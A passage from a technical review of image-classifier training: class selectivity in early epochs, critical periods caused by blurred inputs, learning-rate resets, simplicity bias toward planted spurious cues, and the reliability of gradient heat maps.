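Class supervision of low layers fails for the opposite reason. A greedy low layer is thoroughly trained, and its features separate the classes better than those of an ordinary low layer, but it retains too little information for the layers above. Every remedy restores access to features that don't immediately help classification, through dense connections, image reconstruction or a local classifier deep enough to use them. This is good evidence that low layers *should* stay fairly general when high layers depend on them alone.

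These accuracy figures are for whole images, so they don't show which regions a local classifier uses. A classifier that averages over all positions could classify an image of a bird from a patch of sky as easily as from the bird. Class activation maps from each local classifier would show whether low layers that are forced to discriminate rely on the object or on a spurious cue like the green border.

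The successful networks also don't refute the claim that low layers *must* hold some non-discriminative features. Attaching a classifier to a low layer does little harm to a DenseNet's accuracy, and layer-wise training can match end-to-end training on VGG-11, but in both cases the low layers can still hold general features alongside discriminative ones. To refute the claim, an experiment would have to remove the general features from the low layers without reducing the network's final accuracy.

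## Experiments that disturb the first epochs

To test whether later learning depends on what the first epochs produce, researchers have to disturb only those epochs and see whether the network ends up worse. Freezing a low layer or giving it its own classifier doesn't test this, because it changes the whole training run. Some researchers have penalised class selectivity in the first epochs, and others have blurred the training images. Both disturbances do harm. Researchers use the term "critical period" for both, but the harm is less permanent than that term suggests.

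### A number for class selectivity

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs and measured the class selectivity of the units after every epoch. They averaged a unit's activation over all positions of its feature map, and then over all images of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these class averages and μ_rest is the mean of all the others, the selectivity index is

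SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 0.9 for its preferred class and 0.3 for the rest has an index of 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The index is 1 if the unit responds to a single class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero when a unit never responds.)

A unit with a low index can still help tell classes apart. Suppose a unit responds equally to 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and not at all to the other 500. Its index is about 0.33, although its response rules out half the classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, acknowledge this weakness but use the index because it resembles other common measures and is differentiable, so it can be included in a training loss.

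A bigger drawback for studying discriminative regions is that the index uses a unit's average activation over the image, which discards location. On a 7 × 7 grid, a unit with an activation of 9.8 at the cat's head and zero elsewhere has the same average, 0.2, as a unit with an activation of 0.2 everywhere. The index can't distinguish the two, and it would not change if a unit's response moved from the head to the wall.

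### Up in one epoch, down in the next few

In the ResNet-50 networks that Ranadive and colleagues trained, selectivity jumped in all four stages of layers during the first epoch. Checkpoints from within that epoch show the rise after only 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of ImageNet. Selectivity then stayed high in the highest stage, but in the lower three it dropped over three to five epochs and slowly settled. The final values were about 0.7 in the highest stage, 0.4 in the one below, and 0.2 to 0.3 in the lowest two.

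To test whether the network relied on its selective units, they set units to zero one after another, starting with the most selective, and repeated this at many epochs. They scaled accuracy so that the intact network scored 100 at every epoch. In the first and third stages, removing the selective units lowered accuracy more in early epochs than in late ones; in the second stage the trend was less clear. Removing units in random order lowered accuracy by about the same amount at every epoch, so the networks were not simply more fragile at the start.

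The same curves also show that, in those three stages, removing random units did more damage than removing selective units at *every* epoch, including the first ones. So the selective units in low and middle layers mattered more in early epochs than later, but still less than units picked at random. The selective units were more important than random ones only in the highest stage.

### Is the network nearly linear at first?

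Ranadive and colleagues also compared the stages with one another using CKA, which measures whether images that are similar in one set of features are also similar in another. In the first few epochs, the lowest stage closely resembled the highest stage and the output layer. The similarity then fell and stayed low.

They take this as a sign that the network starts out close to linear. A stack of linear layers computes a single linear function of the image, so the high layers add nothing that a low layer couldn't compute alone. On this account, all layers learn crude class-selective features together, and the skip connections carry those from the low layers to the output. Such features would be shortcuts, which the network stops using once its high layers can do something better.

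In the earlier example with red and blue dots, a nearly linear network could use the green border but not the dots, because no linear function of the dots separates the classes.

Ranadive and colleagues offer this account as speculation. It is plausible, but CKA is weak evidence for it. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes neighbouring layers similar whether or not they are linear. CKA can also be high between networks that have learned little in common. A more direct check would be to feed the network the average of two images and compare the result with the average of its outputs for each image, which would match if the network were linear.

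### Training against selectivity

Removing units shows what a network relies on once it has learned to use them. To test whether it has to learn them at all, Leavitt and Morcos added selectivity to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + β · (mean selectivity index)

A positive β penalises selectivity and a negative β rewards it (the paper uses the opposite sign). The term was applied to all convolutional layers throughout training, and 20 networks were trained for each setting.

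For a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a penalty of strength 1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. At strength 3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its level without the penalty. Accuracy dropped below that level only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 lost 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell twentyfold, and a VGG-16 lost about 1 point when its selectivity fell tenfold.

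A network could lower the penalty and remain selective by spreading its selectivity across units. Suppose unit 1 averages 5.5 for cats and 5 for dogs, while unit 2 averages 5 for both. Unit 1 has an index of 0.5/10.5, or about 0.05, and unit 2 has an index of zero. But the difference between the units is 0.5 for cats and 0 for dogs, which is perfectly selective, and the next layer can easily compute it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. The stronger the penalty, the less selectivity they found, so the networks had not merely spread it across units. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the amount they found hardly changed.

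These results show that a network can classify well with little selectivity in its individual units. They don't rule out that selectivity is briefly useful, because a mild penalty may leave enough of it in the first epochs.

### The penalty from the first epoch on

Ranadive and colleagues applied the same penalty, at a strength of 20, only to the lowest three stages and varied when it was on.

| When the penalty is on | Accuracy |
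|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward | Much lower, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Almost the same as without a penalty |
| First four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

The researchers conclude that class selectivity in low and middle layers is essential in the first epoch but unnecessary afterwards. If they are right, the features that matter most at the start of training are class-selective. This conflicts with the simplest account, in which a network first learns generic features and then builds discriminative ones from them.

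The last row of the table weakens the case that the first epoch is special. A network kept from developing selectivity during the first four epochs still caught up once the penalty was removed. Every network that did well had at least one epoch without the penalty, and the only one that failed had none. One such epoch may be enough, whenever it occurs. Switching the penalty off only for epoch 10, for example, would test this, but Ranadive and colleagues report no such run.

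The result also depends on a strong penalty. At a strength of 1, the timing made little difference. At a strength of 5, applying the penalty from epoch 0 was worse than applying it from epoch 5, and at 10 and 20 it was much worse. This fits Leavitt and Morcos's finding that mild penalties are harmless or even helpful.

### What else a strong penalty does

If the mean index is 0.3, a penalty with a strength of 20 adds 6 to the loss. The cross-entropy of a network that guesses among 1,000 classes is 6.9, so at the start the penalty is nearly as large as the classification loss. The quickest way to reduce the penalty is to make every unit respond equally to everything, which removes much more than class information. The penalty's size alone can't explain the harm, since it was just as strong in the runs where it was introduced at epoch 5, when the cross-entropy was already lower. But a network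 that has already learned something may tolerate a disturbance that prevents an untrained one from learning.

The penalty may also have suppressed more than class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index separately for each batch of images. If Ranadive and colleagues did the same, about three quarters of the images in a batch would have been the only one of their class, because each batch held 256 images drawn from 1,000 classes. A unit's "preferred class" would then often have been a single image, and the penalty would have discouraged the unit from responding more to one image than to another for any reason, including an ordinary edge or texture.

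One could check this by assigning the training images to 1,000 random groups and penalising selectivity for those groups instead of the classes. If accuracy fell as much as it did with the class penalty, the drop would have little to do with class selectivity.

Results from smaller networks are another reason for caution. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, selectivity rose sharply in early epochs only in the highest two stages, yet applying the penalty from epoch 0 still did more harm than applying it from epoch 5. Either the harm comes from removing the peak in the third stage, or some of it doesn't come from removing a peak.

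Extra selectivity didn't help either. When Ranadive and colleagues rewarded it in the lowest three stages for four epochs, at strengths of 10 and 20, the selectivity index rose close to 1 and the networks did much worse. Weaker rewards of 1 and 5 in all stages were also harmful, even when they lasted a single epoch. This agrees with the experiments on low-layer classifiers, where forcing low layers to separate the classes reduced accuracy in higher layers.

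With both the penalty and the reward, the networks assigned too many images to a handful of classes for the first few epochs. One might have expected the penalty to do the opposite, because it kept units from responding selectively to any one class. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network without selective units has trouble learning at first and overpredicts a few classes, although this comparison covers only two networks.

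### Blurred images and critical periods

In biology, a "critical period" is a time in early life when a lack of normal input does permanent damage. For example, a kitten with one eye covered during its first months may never see properly with that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar period in image classifiers.

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* describes an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a network made up only of convolutional layers. The network first trained on blurred photographs, made by shrinking each one from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. It then trained on the sharp photographs for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than 40 to 60 epochs, the finished network made up to three times as many errors as one trained only on sharp photographs.

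Other disturbances had quite different effects:

| First epochs | Lasting effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurred photographs | Large |
| Photographs upside down | Almost none |
| Class names swapped ("cat" for every dog, and so on) | Almost none |
| Random noise instead of photographs | Some, but less than blur |

Turning a photograph upside down preserves its fine detail. Swapping the class labels leaves the photographs unchanged, and the network can correct the mistake in its last layer. Achille and colleagues therefore argue that only disturbances of low-level image structure have a critical period. Early training on noise does less lasting harm than early training on blurred photographs, even though noise contains no information about photographs. They explain that a network trained on noise has learned nothing about photographs, while one trained on blurred photographs has wrongly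 learned that photographs have no fine structure.

They also blurred the images for only 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. Blur did the most damage when it began at around epoch 30, during the phase of rapid learning, and very little when it began after accuracy had levelled off. Epochs are hard to compare across datasets because they contain different numbers of weight updates. Thirty epochs of CIFAR-10 come to about 12,000 updates at the batch size they used, which is only about 2.4 times the roughly 5,000 in the first ImageNet epoch of the selectivity experiments.

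In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) estimated when the critical period ends from how quickly the weights were still turning away from their starting direction. They stopped using compute-intensive extra training images after that point, which cut training time by up to 60 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

### Why fine detail can come too late

Shrinking a photograph from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels leaves one value for every 16 original pixels, so stripes one pixel wide turn into plain grey. Once the image is enlarged again, neighbouring pixels are almost equal, which affects what the first layer can learn. Suppose a filter has weights w₁ and w₂ for two neighbouring pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂. If δ is the error signal passed back to the filter, the updates to the weights are proportional to δx₁ and δx₂. Since x₁ ≈ x₂, both weights change by almost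 the same amount, so the difference between them, which would make the filter respond to a fine edge, barely changes.

The first-layer filters that Achille and colleagues found match this. Many had abrupt changes between neighbouring weights after normal training, but all were smooth after training on blurred images. The filters stayed smooth when sharp images arrived only after the critical period, even though fine detail was now available and would have reduced the errors.

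From blurred images, a network can learn that a roundish shape of a certain colour is evidence for a cat's head, but the eyes and whiskers can't become discriminative until some layer resolves them. If the first layer never develops filters for fine edges, the layers above either lack that detail or have to extract it from filters poorly suited to it.

The blur result is the best evidence in these experiments that generic features from early epochs support discriminative ones later. A fine edge filter favours no class by itself, yet networks that fail to develop such filters classify worse. This evidence isn't conclusive, because blur also removes class-specific details, such as the pattern of a cat's coat, and the high layers have spent those epochs adapting to coarse shapes. Swapping the class names did no lasting harm, so the first epochs can supply useful features even when all the names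 are wrong. But a network trained with swapped names still learns to separate cats from dogs, so this experiment doesn't show that generic features alone would be enough.

### The strength of connections

Achille and colleagues explain critical periods with the Fisher information of the weights, which measures how much the network's output probabilities change when the weights change slightly. A weight with low Fisher information can take a different value, or disappear, with little effect. For the whole network they use

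tr(F) = E[‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²]

where the average runs over training images x and over labels y drawn from the network's own predictions p_w.

In normal training, this quantity rose steeply at first and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with the quantity. Normally trained networks had most of their information in the middle layers. When the images stayed blurred until epoch 100, the highest layers held most of it, and this hardly changed after training switched to sharp images. When the blur ended sooner, some of the information moved back to the middle layers. Achille and colleagues conclude that the network loses the ability to redistribute information among its layers, which they call a loss of information plasticity.

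The redistribution of Fisher information between layers is more informative than the fall in its total. For a network with two classes and one weight that multiplies a feature x, the Fisher information is p(1 − p)x², where p is the probability of the first class. This equals 0.25x² when p is 0.5 and about 0.01x² when p is 0.99. The total can therefore fall because the network's predictions have become more confident, without any loss of its ability to change. Achille and colleagues also fitted the information curve to the sensitivity curve with three adjustable constants, which makes it easier to align two curves that each rise and fall once.

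### Critical periods without any nonlinearity

Real networks are too complicated to show which ingredient causes a critical period. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, therefore studied networks without ReLU or any other nonlinear function. In one model, the input reaches the output through two separate pathways, A and B, like the signals from two eyes. If k_A and k_B are the strengths with which the pathways carry a certain feature, and s is the strength the task requires, then for pathways of D layers with equally large weights in each layer

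dk_A/dt ∝ k_A^(2 − 2/D) · (s − k_A − k_B)

and likewise for B. The last factor is the remaining error, which both pathways share. The first factor gives the stronger pathway an advantage that grows with depth. If A is four times as strong as B, both grow equally fast with one layer. With two layers A grows four times as fast, and with four layers eight times as fast.

When Kleinman and colleagues stopped B from learning for the first 150 epochs, A learned every feature. B learned nothing after its release, because no error remained to correct. The network learns features one after another, the strongest first, as in saddle-to-saddle learning. Stopping B in the middle of training affected only the features not yet learned, and stopping it late had no effect. When Kleinman and colleagues permanently removed one feature from A, B learned exactly that feature.

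The model explains how an early disturbance can leave permanent traces in a system whose ability to learn never declines. But the trained network computes the same function however the pathways divide the work, so the disturbance does not reduce accuracy in this model. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also points out that the effect arises because the experimenters built a defect into one half of the network and the other half compensates for it.

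Kleinman and colleagues did find a loss of accuracy in a second model, linear networks trained to fill in a 100 × 100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. The table was built from five basic patterns. Training first on a table built from ten patterns caused lasting errors in two-layer networks and more in three-layer networks, but none in a one-layer network. The effect disappeared with 3,000 or more known entries, because fewer wrong solutions then fit the data.

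The ten-pattern table is not a good counterpart to blurred images, because blur makes images simpler and the table made the initial data more complex. Starting with a simpler table of two patterns did no harm. A closer match to blur is an experiment in which the network first received only 1,000 of 1,500 known entries. This caused lasting errors in deeper networks if it went on for long enough.

### Resetting the learning rate

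In the blur experiments, the learning rate shrank by 3 per cent every epoch. After 100 blurred epochs, it was below 5 per cent of its original value, so training on sharp images began with only small weight updates. A network trained on sharp images from the start had the same number of sharp epochs, but with much larger updates.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment with a ResNet-18 and found the same pattern of damage. Resetting the learning rate to its original value when the blur ended almost closed the gap. The larger the new rate, the better the network recovered, and restarting at a lower rate than the schedule called for widened the gap.

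Achille and colleagues tried to rule out the learning rate as the cause by keeping it constant, and they still found a critical period. But they kept it at 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting value in their main experiment. Their result shows that a critical period doesn't require a falling learning rate, but a network might still recover at a high one.

The learning rate, too, is only part of the explanation. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs recovered under the same schedule. A low rate evidently does harm only if the first epochs leave the network with something that takes large steps to undo, such as a first layer full of smooth filters. On this reading, a network can still learn fine detail that arrives late, but this requires bigger changes than the end of an ordinary schedule allows.

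Pawlak also found that starting with just 1,000 sharp photographs, 2 per cent of the training set, left a larger gap than any of the image corruptions. These photographs had all the fine detail the network needed, but there were too few of them, and the network presumably learned features that fitted them and little else. Resetting the learning rate closed this gap completely.

In another experiment, Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes in the first epochs. The finished networks often confused these classes with the others, and he reports that resetting the learning rate helps less here. A likely reason is that the corruption separates the classes. If only the cats are blurred, blur becomes a spurious cue for "cat" and sharpness a cue against it, and the network has to unlearn both when all the photographs become sharp.

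### Removing the blur gradually

In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) dispute that blur in early epochs is simply harmful. Babies start with blurred vision, and earlier work on face recognition had found that networks trained first on blurred faces developed larger effective receptive fields and recognised faces better. For CIFAR-10, Raj and colleagues used 13 epochs of strong blur, then 27 of weaker blur and 160 of mostly sharp images. Each later stage included some images with the earlier levels of blur, which made up about a fifth of the images in the last 160 epochs.

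The table gives error rates for a ResNet-18 on clean test images and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and snow.

| Training images | Error, clean | Error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp throughout | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Blur reduced in steps, then mixed in | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| A fifth of images blurred throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| 20 epochs of strong blur, then sharp only | 20.2% | 23.5% |

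Gradual blur made the network considerably more robust but added about one error per hundred clean images. The trade-off was worse for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. Its clean error rose from 11.0 to 16.0 per cent, while its error on corrupted images fell by less than 3 points.

Blurring a random fifth of the images throughout training (third row) gave nearly the same robustness as the whole curriculum. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training on some blurred images, and at most a small part comes from showing them first.

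The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Achille and colleagues found severe damage only when blur lasted beyond 40 to 60 epochs, but in this experiment 20 epochs of blur nearly quadrupled the error. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the network forgetting what it learned from blurred images once training on them stops. That could explain errors on blurred images, but not on clean ones, which the network had been training on for 180 epochs.

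They are also the only ones here who looked at the regions themselves, using Grad-CAM maps of three corrupted photographs. The highlighted areas were larger and covered more of the object when the network had trained with gradual blur. A network that started with coarse shapes might well keep using larger parts of the object. But the comparison covers only three photographs. The network was also still training on blurred images in its last epoch, so the broader maps could come from that late blur as easily as from the early blur.

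## Experiments with cues planted at known positions

A heat map that highlights a cat's ears in a photograph can look convincing and still be wrong, because nobody knows which region the network ought to use. Some researchers therefore build images from blocks and control how each block relates to the class. One block shows the class, and another holds a cue whose difficulty and reliability they choose. They then rearrange the blocks to find out which one the network uses.

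### Scrambling one block at a time

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. In one class, the digit is always 0 and the photograph always shows a car. In the other, the digit is always 1 and the photograph always shows a truck. Either the digit or the photograph is enough to tell the classes apart, but the digit is much easier to recognise.

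To find out which block a trained network uses, the experimenters scramble one block by replacing the digit in each test image with a random digit from the test set. They leave the photograph unchanged. The digits then carry no information about the class and match it only half the time, by chance, so a network that relies on the digits alone drops to 50 per cent accuracy.

Suppose d is +1 for the digit 1 and −1 for the digit 0, and v is +1 for a truck and −1 for a car. Suppose also that a network predicts "truck" when its score is positive. The table gives the accuracy of three such networks.

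| Score | Intact images | Digits scrambled | Vehicles scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3d | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 3d + v | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2d + 2v | 100% | 75% | 75% |

In the bottom row, the two blocks conflict in half of the scrambled images. These images get a score of zero, so the network classifies them at chance and gets a quarter of all the images wrong.

The top two rows have the same accuracies, but the scores show that only the second network uses the vehicle. Scrambling the vehicles changes nothing in the first network, but it shrinks the second network's score from 4 to 2 whenever the blocks conflict. Shah and colleagues therefore compare the scores as well as the accuracies.

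Scrambling has an advantage over covering a region with a grey square, because each block still looks like one from the training set and only the combination is new.

### A simple cue can crowd out a better one

Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on these images, including a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, and all four relied on the digits alone. Scrambling the vehicles left even the networks' scores essentially unchanged. The vehicles were also informative, since a GoogLeNet trained on them alone reached 95.4 per cent. This tendency to rely on the simplest sufficient feature is called simplicity bias.

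"Simple" is hard to define for pictures, so they also trained networks on lists of 50 numbers, where each number is one feature. A single threshold on the simple feature separates the classes. On a complex feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands along the number line, so separating them takes several thresholds.

In one test, the simple feature predicted the class for only 95 per cent of examples, while each of the 49 complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks were 94 to 95 per cent accurate on new examples, but only 50 per cent accurate when the simple feature was scrambled. Networks of the same size reached 100 per cent when the data didn't contain the simple feature. So a network won't necessarily learn the feature that best separates the classes. Searching over learning rate, batch size and two other training settings didn't help.

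The bias depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used collages of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in ten classes. A network with ReLU relied on the digits, and its accuracy on the photographs was at chance, 10 per cent. Replacing ReLU with an activation function optimised for the photographs made the network rely more on them, but it still did worse than a network trained on photographs without misleading digits. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds with projected gradient descent, which restricts how the weights may move. Probes extracted much more information about the photographs from the middle layers of networks trained in late rounds than from those trained in early rounds.

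### What a network can read before training

These results come from fully trained networks, so they can't show which cue the networks learned first. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared networks before and after training. Each of their images contains one shape with one texture and one colour, at a random position. The three features occupy the same pixels, so there is no separate block to scramble, and they instead trained a linear probe for each feature.

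In an untrained AlexNet, a probe could read colour perfectly from the highest convolutional layer. Shape was harder to read and texture harder still, but the probe's accuracy was above chance for both. In networks trained on images where colour and shape predicted the class equally well, colour was much easier to read than shape. When shape and texture were the two equally predictive features, shape was much easier to read than texture.

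The network thus favoured whichever feature was easier to read before training. These are only two comparisons, and chance alone would produce this result a quarter of the time, but the same order appeared in a ResNet-50. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar preference in a small network trained on lists of 32 bits. Each list had an easy cue, which a single linear layer can read, and a hard one, which requires combining bits as in the example of the red and blue dots. The hard cue was right 90 per cent of the time, yet the network relied more on the easy cue even when that was right only 80 per cent of the time.

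Training can also make the feature that loses this competition harder to decode. When colour predicted the class as well as shape did, shape was harder to decode from some layers of AlexNet after training than before. A part of the image can therefore become less discriminative in the network's representation during training even though it still predicts the class perfectly.

### Whether the better feature arrives later

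Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, followed a core feature and a spurious cue through training. Their inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. The core feature, computed from some of the entries, always gives the correct class. The spurious cue, computed from other entries, agrees with the core feature in a chosen share of examples, usually 90 per cent. To see which one the network used, they tested the network on examples where the two agree only half the time.

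They built the features in two ways:

- A parity feature is the product of several entries, four for the cue and ten for the core. The red and blue dots are a parity of two. No smaller group of the entries favours either class, so learning nine of the ten is no help.
- A staircase feature depends on the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to seven terms for the cue and 14 for the core. The first entry alone is already weak evidence for the class, and learning each term helps with the next.

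With parities, the network first learned the cue and relied on it almost completely. The core feature emerged later and overtook it. With staircases, the network learned both at the same time, so networks don't always learn a spurious cue before the real feature. The staircase result also shows that complex discriminative features can develop from simpler discriminative ones, without a non-discriminative stage.

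The network keeps learning the core feature after it has learned the cue. Even when the cue was right 99 per cent of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, but it took much longer. Once the network has fully learned such a cue, the calculated gradient towards the core feature is only 4 per cent of the original. Simpler cues caused longer delays because the network learned them sooner.

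Learning the core feature also didn't erase a reliable cue. The network used largely separate units for the two, and the cue's units continued to influence the output. Only a weak cue, correct about 60 per cent of the time, faded as the network came to rely on the core feature.

In the experiments with digits and vehicles, by contrast, the network never learned the harder feature, because the digit and vehicle in an image never conflict. Once the network has learned the digits, almost no error is left to train a response to vehicles.

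The result for the cue that was right 95 per cent of the time needs another explanation, which may be the amount of data. Shah and colleagues used a fixed training set, and their networks fitted 98 to 99.9 per cent of it, apparently by memorising most of the examples that the simple feature couldn't classify. Qiu and colleagues supplied new examples throughout training, so memorising old ones didn't help. When they limited the data, slower learning of the core feature did lead to worse results.

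A network can also learn the core feature before relying on it. When Qiu and colleagues refitted only the last layer, using examples in which the cue and the core feature agreed half the time, the network relied more on the core feature. The gain was largest in early epochs. In an image classifier, a heat map from an early checkpoint might show only the spurious region, even though the network had already learned the features needed to recognise the real one.

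Some methods for removing spurious cues depend on the order of learning. They stop training in an early epoch, assume that the network has learned only the cue, and treat the examples it misclassifies as those where the cue is wrong. This worked well for parities. For staircases and a harder set of composite images, the examples found this way overlapped poorly with those where the cue was actually wrong. Of the examples in at least one of the two groups, fewer than half were in both.

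### Finding a bad cue by the second epoch

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue that a spurious cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They measure difficulty by prediction depth, the layer from which a nearest-neighbour vote no longer changes. To test this, they stacked images from two collections, with the spurious cue on top and the core feature below, and trained a ResNet-18 on two classes. They then blacked out the top half.

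| Spurious cue | Core feature | Accuracy, both halves | Accuracy, core only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Japanese characters (5) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5) | 99.97% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| White patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.8% |

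The network used the easier half in the first five rows. The last row is less clear. Its standard deviation over four runs was 20 points, so some runs evidently relied on the digits much more than others. Accuracy with both halves visible is almost the same in every row, so it doesn't indicate which half the network used.

If easy cues are the dangerous ones, they should appear in low layers and in early epochs. To test this, Murali and colleagues first trained a VGG-16 on ten classes of Japanese characters, with a white patch at a different position for each class. The average prediction depth fell from 5.25 without patches to 1.06 with them, and Grad-CAM maps from the first layer highlighted the patch. On characters without patches, the network's accuracy was about 8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

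In two of their chest X-ray collections, the sick and healthy patients came from different sources, and a DenseNet-121 reached its final prediction for many images within the first four layers. Pneumonia and Covid-19 are hard to diagnose from an X-ray, so such early predictions were suspicious. Grad-CAM maps from layer 4 highlighted areas outside the lungs.

The third dataset contains a cue that nobody planted, the chest drain. Doctors use chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in the image is a good sign that the patient has or had the condition. After one epoch, the distribution of prediction depths already had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The two lower peaks hardly changed afterwards, while the peak at layer 88 grew as the network's predictions for harder images stabilized. Maps from low layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects.

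To check whether the drains mattered, Murali and colleagues measured how often the network scored a random sick patient above a random healthy one. It did so 94% of the time when the sick patients had drains and 74% when they didn't, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. Patients with and without drains may differ in other ways, so the drains may not explain the whole gap.

A peak in low layers shows that a feature is easy, which doesn't make it spurious. A network that recognised fire engines by their red paint might produce the same peak. Someone still has to judge whether the task should be that easy and whether the highlighted region belongs to the class. For hard medical tasks, that judgement is fairly safe, and a warning after one or two epochs is useful.

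### When gradients mark the empty block

Composite images can also be used to test the heat maps. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) placed a digit, 0 or 1, next to a block with a fixed pattern of lines that was the same for both classes. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Their networks classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly, and blacking out the line pattern changed almost no predictions, so the digit is the discriminative region.

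They then computed the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, one of the oldest kinds of heat map. In ordinary networks, the gradients highlighted both blocks.

For example, suppose each block has two pixels and the network applies the same detector, with weights 2 and −1, to both blocks and adds the results. The digit's pixels are 3 and 1, which adds 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 to the score. The line pattern's pixels are 1 and 2, which adds 2·1 − 1·2 = 0. But the gradients are the same in both blocks, 2 and −1, because the network would respond to a digit in either place.

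Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image shows where the digit is in other images. To test the explanation, they trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradients highlighted only the digit. In networks trained to withstand small image changes designed to cause errors, the gradients also highlighted only the digit, even when its position varied. Why that training helps is still unknown.

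Plain gradients had passed the weight-randomisation test, but that test doesn't check whether a map marks the right place. In a study of training, leakage could create a false trend. As a network learned to recognise digits in both positions, its gradients would spread to the empty block even though that block never affected a prediction.

The example doesn't discredit Grad-CAM in the same way, because Grad-CAM also uses the activations and would give 5 for the digit and 0 for the lines.

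Shah and colleagues also looked for the problem in real images. They blacked out all but the pixels with the largest gradients in each image and trained a new network on the results, then did the same for the pixels with the smallest gradients. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever less than 40 per cent of the image was kept. For a simpler network on photographs of house numbers, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. This test is less decisive than the one with blocks, because the new networks may learn from the outline of the blacked-out area as well as the remaining pixels.

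### Vision transformers and planted patches

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared them with vision transformers and fully connected networks on four datasets of small images. They added a white 4 × 4 pixel patch whose position indicated the class, then tested each network with and without the patches. All three kinds were nearly perfect with the patches and much less accurate without them. Accuracy fell most for the transformers and least for the convolutional networks.

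This ranking may reflect the choice of cue more than the networks. Every class has the same white patch, so only the patch's position is informative. A convolutional network that averages its features over all positions can't easily use that information, whereas a transformer receives each image patch's position as part of its input. Murali and colleagues similarly point out that such a cue is harmless to a network that processes image patches separately and ignores their positions. A cue based on colour or texture might well produce a different ranking.

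Suhail and Sethi also found that accuracy without the patches kept falling as training continued, whereas Qiu and colleagues saw the core feature catch up. The likely reason is again that the patch always matched the label, so there were no training images where the core feature predicted the class and the patch did not.

The same difference may explain a disagreement about the learning rate. Suhail and Sethi report that high learning rates increase reliance on the patch, while *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) claims the reverse. That paper studies cues that are sometimes wrong in the training images. A high learning rate could help a network stop relying on a cue that causes errors, but not on a cue that is always correct during training.

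### How far a collage resembles a photograph

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that researchers use composite images partly because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Stacking two pictures avoids the problem because each picture counts as one feature. In a photograph of a cat, by contrast, the ears, fur and outline of the head share pixels, so scrambling the fur also alters the ears. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real core features and spurious cues may not be fully separate.

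The gap in difficulty is also unusually large. Telling a 0 from a 1 is one of the easiest image classification tasks, and Qiu and colleagues criticise common test collections for pairing very simple cues with much harder core features. This gap probably makes networks seem to rely on a single cue more completely than they usually do. Setpal and Liu's network for bird photographs, for example, used both the birds and the backgrounds.

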